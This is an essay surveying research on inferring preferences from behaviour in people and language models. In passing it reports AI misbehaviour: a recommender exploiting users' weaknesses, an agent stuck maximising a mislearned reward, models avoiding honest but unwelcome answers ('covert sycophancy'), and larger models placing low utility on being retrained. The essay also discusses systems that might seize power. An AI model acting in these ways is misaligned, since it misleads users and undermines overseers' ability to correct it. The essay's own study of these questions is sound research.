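These theorems are about guarantees, which a single peculiar pair of reward functions can break, so they don't show that programs usually go this far wrong. Few people would believe that a walker gets a reward of 905 points for entering a bakery and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. A program that considered only modest values for a few shops, like the one Evans and colleagues built, would never infer this. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the range of rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the range still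 includes the true reward. That seems a safe assumption for people and shops, but it relies on what we already know about what people want.

### When the program has the right planner

A companion paper by Skalse and Abate, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), covers cases where the program is given the person's exact discount function. Only exponential discounting keeps a person's plans consistent over time. With any other kind, we also have to specify how the person deals with changes of mind. In their example, someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 is considering gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising in the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worth doing. After joining,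 exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home seems better.

| Type of person | Joins | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: sticks to the original plan | yes | yes |
| Naive: expects to stick to it but doesn't | yes | no |
| Sophisticated: foresees the change of mind | no | no |

All three have the same wishes and discount the future in the same way. But a program that assumes they are rational would infer that one wants to be fit, another enjoys paying and getting nothing in return, and the third has no interest in gyms.

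Skalse and Abate prove that even a program that has unlimited data and knows the person is naive can't generally work out what the person would do with the same wishes and ordinary exponential discounting. The cause is the same as at the bakery. To someone whose k is 1, a bonus of 450 now cancels a penalty of 900 one step later, but to someone perfectly patient it leaves a loss of 450. Anyone who wants to help the gym member or the smoker live by their long-run preferences may therefore be unable to tell from behaviour what would satisfy those preferences, even after correctly identifying the bias. Here too the proof allows for rewards of any size, so a sensible limit on what people might want could make the answer recoverable.

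### Limits on attention and foresight

Researchers have since added other human limits to their programs. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers both an agent's goals and how long it thinks before it acts. The method matched or outperformed noisy rationality at inferring where people were going from their routes, what speakers meant, and which move a chess player would make next. The inferred thinking time also rose and fell with measures of players' skill and task difficulty, which suggests it captures something real about the players.

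*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the number of steps a person looks ahead vary by situation, whereas earlier programs fixed it for a whole sequence of actions. It cites a large study of routes in which a ten-step limit on foresight predicted people's choices at least as well as no limit. In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers the intention behind a few demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator plans rationally within limits.

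Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. Each driver forms a simplified picture of the scene, balancing how well they could drive with it against how many objects it includes. Habit also affects what drivers notice. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice that a driver from North Dakota would look out for.

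A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not have noticed it, or she may enjoy sliding. Banerjee and colleagues simulated drivers who tended to ignore ice, and gave standard inverse reinforcement learning an easy version of the problem. They supplied the true penalties for hitting cones and parked cars, and let the algorithm add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount rate. It still reproduced the behaviour badly. The simulated drivers used two icy patches about equally often, while the best imitation used one, largely avoided the other, and sometimes failed to reach its destination. The false account, that the drivers liked ice, didn't fit what they did, so an observer comparing the two accounts could have rejected it on behaviour alone, although an observer who allowed more elaborate rewards could still have made it fit.

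When the researchers gave the program the right kind of model, it recovered the drivers' habits fairly well. Across 1,000 simulated drivers on a simple grid, it accurately estimated how much they ignored ice and cones, but was less accurate about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers watch for parked cars whatever their habits, so their driving reveals little about this habit. In a realistic simulator with ten scenes from recorded traffic, 12 minutes of driving were enough to estimate three other habits of attention. Banerjee and colleagues note that all the drivers were simulated and that the program was given their rewards in advance. It therefore had to infer only the drivers' biases, which is easier than inferring their wishes as well.

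Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that the choice of test matters too. Their simulated players explore a branching tree, lose a point for each junction's reward they reveal, and then choose a path. The researchers want to infer how many steps ahead a player plans and how many revealed rewards it can remember. A tree with only two levels can't distinguish a player who plans two steps ahead from one who plans three, so they choose the tree they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. They found that no single tree is best for every purpose. Better tests help identify which kind of player we are watching, but someone still has to specify the possible kinds.

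Programs that learn people's limits before their wishes also carry a risk. Gorman and Armstrong compared video recommenders that started with different information about their users. One had data only on users' weaknesses. It exploited these as fully as it could at first, and served users' tastes better only as it learned them. Another, which started with data only on tastes, offered better videos at first but became worse for users as it learned their weaknesses. Both were designed to get users to watch videos to the end, so the lesson applies to a program with a goal of its own and less clearly to one designed only to help.

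### Mistaking a means for an end

A program can also misjudge what someone wants when that person makes no mistakes. If a person chooses vegetables over ice cream, they may enjoy vegetables, or they may dislike them and eat them for their health. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that the results can be very bad if a program even slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else.

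Marklund and colleagues' example has three states: a starting point worth 0, a means worth −1 and an end worth 20. They leave the numbers general, and these keep the sums simple. It takes 50 steps on average to get from the starting point to the means, then one step to reach the end and one more to return to the start. The best policy keeps going round, and each round of 52 steps earns 20 − 1 = 19. Suppose a program learns every reward correctly except that it gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1.

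| Policy | Average true reward per step | Average learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 19/52 ≈ 0.37 | 21/52 ≈ 0.40 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 1 |

A machine that maximises the learned reward can stay at the means forever if the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to stay at. This is the worst possible outcome for the person.

The confusion arises naturally when people teach a program by comparing short clips of behaviour. A common method assumes that they judge each clip by the rewards in it. But people also care about where a clip leads, so a more realistic score for a clip that ends in state s is

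(rewards during the clip) + V(s),

where V(s) is the value they expect from then on. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge clips this way, and each comparison is between single steps from the same state, the standard method learns V and mistakes it for the reward. The person chooses perfectly well. The program has the wrong model of how they choose, so it mistakes their expectations for their wishes.

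The three-state theorem doesn't cover realistic environments, and the researchers think their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict for such environments. But they cite a real case that looks very similar. In a 2018 study, a program learned a reward function for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the trained player stayed there instead of going on. The researchers also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. It might keep asking a patient to resist washing for one minute and never work up to longer periods, because it earns nothing more once the patient is cured.

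### A robot that walks like a person

Researchers designed these methods for people, or for simulated agents with human-like flaws. To see how much the methods depend on human-likeness, suppose a film company builds a robot extra that copies the naive walker. On any map, it takes the same steps she would, including the turn into the doughnut shop. Its only reward is 1 for each step that matches hers. It wants neither the meal nor the doughnut, and it never makes a mistake.

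| Method | What researchers add to the behaviour | Likely conclusion about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | the softmax rule | it likes doughnuts |
| Evans and colleagues | a list of human errors | it prefers the café but gives in to temptation |
| Shah and colleagues, near-rational start | a planner close to rational | it likes certain places |
| Shah and colleagues, some rewards known | the true rewards in some tasks | could be correct |
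| Banerjee and colleagues | the reward and a list of habits of attention | it overlooks things that it in fact detects |

The method of Evans and colleagues gives the best account of the woman and a false account of the robot. Given the same behaviour and assumptions, a program will give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Starting from near-rationality doesn't help, even though the robot is perfectly rational, because the program assigns rewards to squares on the map and the robot's reward is attached to its steps. If the program allowed rewards for steps, it could infer the robot's real wish, but that wish would fit the woman just as well.

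The mistake matters to anyone who wants to help, because closing the doughnut shop would help the walker reach the meal she set out for but would do nothing for the robot, which would follow her route to the café and care no more about arriving there than at the doughnut shop.

In practice, an observer would not know that the robot matches her on every map. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, assuming the agent acts on an internal model of the world. So an observer who has seen a few walks is uncertain both about what the robot will do on the next map and about what it wants, and more walks reduce only the first uncertainty.

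Of the additions in the table, only knowing the true rewards in some tasks could differ between the woman and the robot. An engineer could read the robot's reward from its design and supply it, and a program that allowed rewards for steps could then learn how the robot turns rewards into movements. The woman has no blueprint, so researchers would have to take her word for what she wants, or choose tasks so simple that they felt sure what any person would want. If they used those same tasks to teach the program about the robot, they would wrongly supply human wants, such as wanting lunch, as the robot's rewards.

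## Language models that choose as people do

Language models start their training in a similar way to the imaginary robot extra. In *pre-training*, developers adjust a network until it is good at predicting the next piece of text, or *token*, in a large collection of mostly human writing, which produces a *base model*. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and act as a helpful assistant, often by rewarding replies that people rate highly. The finished network gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. A program turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random.

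A language model trained on human text often chooses as a person would. Similar brains support the human-likeness assumption for other people, but a language model may resemble us only because it learned from our writing. We also can't conclude that the model wants to match human text the way the robot wanted to match the walker's steps. We specified the robot's reward in the example, whereas developers used the training score to make the model, which may now pursue something else, or nothing.

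### Do the choices fit a ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ with standard deviation σ, so the chance of choosing x over y is

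Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

This scheme fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

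These results show that the choices are orderly, but the method already involves a decision about what counts as bias. Models sometimes favour an option because of its place in the list. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. One could also say that it prefers whichever option comes first. Hardly anyone would, for much the same reason that hardly anyone thinks shoppers want their bids to match their social security numbers.

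Another result shows how the same pattern of choices can be read as a bias or as a value. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. They took this as a sign that these models put considerable weight on the future. Evans and colleagues had used the same kind of curve to explain why a walker gives in to a doughnut she had planned to avoid. The models may also answer this way because people do.

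### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a batch of items and a batch twice as large, such as 10 or 20 temperatures to convert. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Most models chose the smaller batch more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

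In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. The effect was large enough that they would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *covert sycophancy*, because the model avoids disappointing anyone.

Their analysis assumes that a model chooses by the softmax rule, with an extra term for the position of each option. That term was large in several models. The researchers removed it when they estimated what models prefer but kept it when they measured coherence, arguing that inconsistent choices are incoherent whatever the cause. Both decisions are defensible, but they treat the same effect of position differently. It is also unclear whether producing more text is a burden for a model. The researchers measured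 effort in tokens and accept that this may not capture what effort is for a model, if it is anything.

An orderly ranking of a model's preferences may have little influence on anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices on average. But according to Wang and colleagues, offering the models outcomes they preferred as incentives had no reliable effect on how well they did tasks. The models may already have been doing their best, or the rankings may describe little more than how they answer questions about preferences.

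Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap. They studied games in which players' own payoffs conflict with those of the group or the environment. A player who keeps everything may not care about the others, or may fail to look beyond the present round. The researchers therefore estimated each model's preferences together with possible flaws: discounting the future, planning only one step ahead, repeating the last action and choosing at random.

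Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests in behavioural economics did not consistently predict choices in the games, but models of behaviour fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. Predicting choices across games is better evidence of a stable preference than consistent answers to one kind of question, though the result still depends on which flaws the researchers chose to consider.

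### What a diagnosis implies about costs

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) infers language models' preferences from their medical decisions. Using simplified cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying, the researchers asked a model how likely the illness was and, separately, whether it would diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the costs that best explained its decisions, assuming that it minimises expected cost with softmax noise.

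Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and deferral 0.5. If the chance of illness is 5 per cent, ruling it out has an expected cost of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which is less than the cost of deferral, so the model should rule it out. If it defers instead, it may treat a missed illness as costing at least 10, it may believe the chance of illness is at least 12.5 per cent, whatever it reported, or it may have made a mistake. As with Alice's call in poker, the observer has to establish what the model believes before inferring what it prefers.

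The researchers checked how often each model's decisions were the best ones given its reported probabilities and a set of costs. They either took the costs from the model's own description or inferred them from its decisions. In a further version, they added the model's probability estimate to the prompt and inferred the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model described | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs inferred when the prompt included its probability |
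|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred error weightings were bound to have some advantage, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Even so, if a hospital asked GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, how it weighs errors, the answer would be a poor guide to the model's decisions.

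The last column is harder to interpret. Without the probability, models deferred almost every time in some settings. They became more decisive when given it, and seemed more averse to deferring. Yamin and colleagues describe this as a change in the models' effective preferences. But the number was the model's own estimate from the same evidence, so it should not have changed a rational agent's decision. We could equally say that the model's preferences stayed the same and that it failed to use its own estimate until it was given the number. A doctor relying on the model would want to know which account is right, because only the second gives a reason to trust one set of decisions, those made with the number, over the other.

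### Two sets of wishes in one assistant

When an AI system chooses for someone else, its choices may reflect the user's wishes, its own or both. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, studies this case mathematically, without testing any models. The chance that the assistant picks x from a menu is

α·u(x)/Σu + (1 − α)·v(x)/Σv,

where u is the user's utility, v is the assistant's own, each sum covers the whole menu, and α is how often the assistant defers to the user. (This α has nothing to do with Armstrong's assumption.)

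Suppose three restaurants are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the user and 1, 2 and 3 to the assistant, and α is one half. The assistant then picks each restaurant a third of the time. If the third one closes, it picks the first with probability 7/15 and the second with probability 8/15. An agent with a single set of utilities would still choose those two equally often, so the change shows that the assistant's choices depend on a second set.

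If the assistant always chooses exactly as the user would, an analyst can't tell whether it shares the user's tastes or sets its own aside. An analyst who sees only the assistant's choices can usually recover both sets of utilities, given at least four options, but can't tell which set is the user's and which is the assistant's. The method also assumes that nothing else about the user or the assistant changes the odds between two options when a third is removed. If a model had one set of wishes but its choices depended on the number of options, an analyst could mistake that for a conflict of wishes.

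The same odd choice therefore ends up in a different place in each study:

| Study | Assumed way of choosing | What an odd choice can become |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | higher utility usually wins | random variation in utility |
| Wang and colleagues | softmax, plus a pull from position | noise or a position bias |
| Yamin and colleagues | lowest expected cost, with softmax noise | noise or a different set of costs |
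| Abels and colleagues | utility, limited by listed flaws | one of the flaws |
| Suleymanov | the user's utility or the assistant's | a second set of wishes |

### Anchors, treats and borrowed fears

Models also show many of the effects that psychologists call biases in people. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four models 100 factual questions with nine possible answers each. Before each question came an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that contained a low or a high number. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. The table shows how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of the range of options:

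| Model | After a low number | After a high number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | −11.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama, base | −3.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −6.3 | +2.3 |

All the shifts go towards the anchor, but their size depends a good deal on the model. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) likewise found mostly positive anchoring in six open models, with large differences between them. Earlier work by Owusu and Feldman suggests that confidence matters too, since unsure models followed an anchor even when they had been accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist it.

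Some effects of this kind are less clearly flaws. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models would choose a premium product. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose it after a cue suggesting pleasure as after one suggesting practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat raised the rate by 248 per cent compared with calling it a normal purchase, and paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36 per cent. A treat is a fairly good reason to buy something nicer, but the source of the money is a worse one because it changes neither the product nor the price.

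Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, looked at how such habits might arise, using two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They told the models about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so this choice doesn't show which currency people like. Both models still leaned towards Tenits when asked for their own preferences. The effect was about as strong as when the models were told that people had given up money to get the favoured currency.

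The researchers then measured *loss aversion* as the weight given to a loss divided by the weight given to an equal gain. GPT-4o initially scored 1.09. It scored 1.79 after reading the abstract of a review that reported an average of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after reading an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models copy human biases even when a scientific paper presents them as biases.

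The model did copy people, but this may not have been a mistake. The prompt told it to answer using only the information provided, which was all about how people treat losses. That could be read as a request to answer like the people in the paper, in which case the model followed its instructions. The currency experiment is better evidence of an error, because the model's conclusion about people's tastes did not follow from their choices.

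### Mistake, forecast or product of training

Suppose a model reads about the wheel of fortune and then offers £3 for a bar of chocolate, but would have offered £1 if the wheel had shown a lower number. To say whether the model made a mistake, we need to decide what it was doing.

| What we take the model to be doing | What it should match | Verdict on the £3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | what people would write | correct, if people anchor this much |
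| Advising a shopper | what the bar is worth to the shopper | an error |
| Acting as its developers intended | the developers' aims | a fault in training, unless they wanted a lifelike shopper |
| Buying for itself | its own reward | depends on its inner design |

A company that uses language models in place of people in market research should want those models to anchor as people do, but it would not want this from the model that buys its office supplies.

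Random choice shows the difference even more clearly. Suppose nine out of ten people in a model's training text choose tea when offered tea or coffee. A model that has learned this chooses coffee one time in ten. Its probabilities are correct as a forecast of what people do, but if the model is an agent that likes tea, choosing coffee is a mistake. The mistake happens because a program outside the network picks the token at random. The user could prevent it by having the program always pick the highest-scoring token, but nobody can make a similar change to a human tea drinker.

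*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses this mechanism to measure preferences. When a model has to answer with a single token, it chooses by exactly the softmax rule that economists apply to shoppers, so Buchanan and Foster treat its logits as utilities. The models they tested rarely made cyclical choices, and in that respect behaved like the rational agents of economics textbooks. But the same rule produces every token a model writes, whether the logits represent wishes or predictions. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" gets a very high logit, and nobody concludes that the model wants Paris to be the capital.

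Comparing base models with their tuned versions can at least show when a habit arose. Both base models in the study by Owusu and colleagues anchored, so assistant training can't be the original source of the effect, although the effect was stronger in Qwen after that training. Pre-training on human text is the likely source, but the study did not test whether the effect came from people's own anchored answers in that text or whether prediction networks pick up nearby numbers for some other reason.

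Knowing the source of a behaviour also would not settle whether it reflects a preference or a bias. People acquire many tastes by copying others. Someone who began drinking coffee because their parents did may now really like it.

### What the inside of a model adds

Researchers have white-box access to an open model and can change any number in it. Owusu and colleagues used this access to find out which connections carry the anchor's influence:

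1. They ran the model on a prompt with the anchor and on the control prompt with Xs.
2. They measured the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that matched the anchor. The anchor made this difference smaller.
3. They ranked the connections between the model's components by how much each seemed to contribute to the change.
4. They ran the control prompt again, kept the top-ranked connections as they were, and gave all the others the values they had in the anchored run.
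5. They checked how much of the original difference came back.

If a small set of connections restores most of the difference, it accounts for most of the anchor's effect. About two thirds of the top 5 per cent of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and a set found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. This suggests that each model has largely one mechanism for both.

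Instruction tuning changed the mechanism more. For low anchors, the top 5 per cent of connections in base Qwen restored 92 per cent of the difference. The connections that mattered most in the tuned version restored only 29 per cent in the base model. So two models can show the same bias while relying partly on different connections, which their answers alone would not reveal. An engineer who wanted to remove anchoring would have to check the connections again after each round of training.

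The method still depends on the researchers' labels. They decided which answer was correct and that the slot machine was irrelevant. Both are easy to decide for questions of fact. For the price of a chocolate bar, there may be no correct option to put into step 2. We could then use the connections to trace how the number affects the price, but we couldn't tell whether its influence is a bias, just as we couldn't for the chocolate buyers H and H′. To apply Armstrong's assumption about what the modeller passes on, we would first have to find a part of the network that works as a modeller.

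Mazeika and colleagues looked for something closer to a reward. They trained *linear probes* to predict the utility of each outcome from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. In larger models, the utilities predicted by the probes explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They conclude that these models contain representations of utility.

The probes show that the information behind the choices is present before the model answers. But the researchers trained them on utilities inferred from the choices, so we can't use them to determine whether those utilities represent what the model wants, what most people would pick or what a good assistant is supposed to say. Asking the model to predict the choices of someone with very different tastes would help. If the probe's readings followed that person's tastes, the model would probably be using the same representation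 to forecast anyone's choices. If the readings stayed the same while the answers changed, there would be a stronger case that they reflect the model's own preferences.

### When behaviour comes from imitation

Some philosophers think we can attribute wishes to a language model without looking inside it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman are interpretationists, who attribute wishes to models based on how the models behave, much as Dennett does with his intentional stance. On this view, it doesn't matter that a model learned its behaviour from people, as long as the wishes we attribute to it predict that behaviour well.

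Interpretationists need more than a ranking that predicts a model's answers to questions about preferences. If the ranking doesn't also predict how hard the model works for what it supposedly prefers, it is a poor basis for attributing wishes. The preferences that Abels and colleagues estimated in one game and used in another are a better basis. Interpretationists also need a reason to reject the anti-rational reading, in which the models pick what they like least, because it would fit the choices in *Utility Engineering* just as well.

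Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch object that a system trained on human text will tend to reproduce the behaviour we take as a sign of a mind, whether or not it has one, so the behaviour is not good evidence of a mind. They are mainly concerned with feelings, but the objection also applies to wishes. Human text contains many complaints about boring work. If training on that text would lead a model to avoid boring work whether or not it minded, then its avoidance is no evidence that it minds.

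The objection is weaker where a model's behaviour isn't what we would expect from imitation. Wang and colleagues asked 20 models to write 400 essays on anything they liked, and a model classified 84 per cent of the essays as "contemplative". Researchers then wrote questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all the types of question that real people had asked. Most people don't write this way, and developers have no obvious reason to train for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that such preferences are *emergent*, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them.

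That is possible, but they had no base models for comparison, so they couldn't tell where the preference came from. Human writing also contains many stories about thoughtful machines, and a model asked what it would do with free time might be continuing such a story. An interpretationist would say this explains how the model got its preference, while Andrews and Birch would see it as another reason to doubt that the model has one.

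The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks instead how human-like an AI system's motivations need to be for it to be safe. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce systems with strange drives, which will lead to disaster. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange. He thinks this would be fatal in a system that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, because small flaws in its goals would then matter enormously. But he would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such a system's reasons for refusing can be quite unlike ours, as long as it does refuse in the situations it meets. He compares this to programs that recognise images differently from how people do but are still reliable enough to use.

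Carlsmith judges how human-like a system is by its overall behaviour, not by whether its parts work like ours. This standard suits judging whether the system will behave safely, but it does not show what the system wants. He also accepts that the stranger a system's motivations are, the harder it is to predict its behaviour in new situations. Relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to refuse power still seems extremely dangerous to him.

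### What would benefit a language model

Someone who wants to treat a model well needs to know more than that it behaves reliably. Philosophers disagree about whether wishes alone could give a system interests or whether it would also need feelings. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status, though they note that preferences may ground claims about welfare. Even if we assume that a model has interests and that satisfying its wishes would serve them, we still have to know which of its choices express wishes.

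Take a model that chooses to sort 10 words when it could have sorted 20:

| Why it chose the shorter list | What might benefit it |
|---|---|
| It dislikes tedious work | fewer tedious tasks |
| It wants to be accurate and expects more mistakes in a long list | a tool for checking its work |
| It wants to be useful, but a habit from training gets in the way | training that removes the habit |
| It reproduces how people react to boring work | nothing to do with the length of the list |

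A developer who gave it less sorting would help it in the first case, fail to address the issue in the second, and deny it what it wants in the third.

Covert sycophancy presents the same difficulty, and it matters more to the user. If a model really dislikes giving people unwelcome news, making it do so leaves the model worse off, though this may be justified. If it instead wants to be honest but training left it with a tendency to avoid awkward questions, removing that tendency would benefit both the model and the user.

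A model may have preferences about being retrained. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences, especially the strongest, had been reversed. If those answers express a wish, retraining such a model would go against it, even if safety justified the change. But the answers may only reflect how people feel about being brainwashed. Asking the model again after retraining would not help much, since it would answer with its new preferences.

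It is also unclear who would benefit. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 personas, and the preferences they inferred from the models' play broadly followed the instructions. The same network could put the environment first in one game and its own payoff first in the next. The preferences may belong to the persona, in which case they last only as long as the instruction does. If they belong to the network, the games may show only how well it plays a role, and someone who protected a forest on its behalf might be serving only the persona's preferences.
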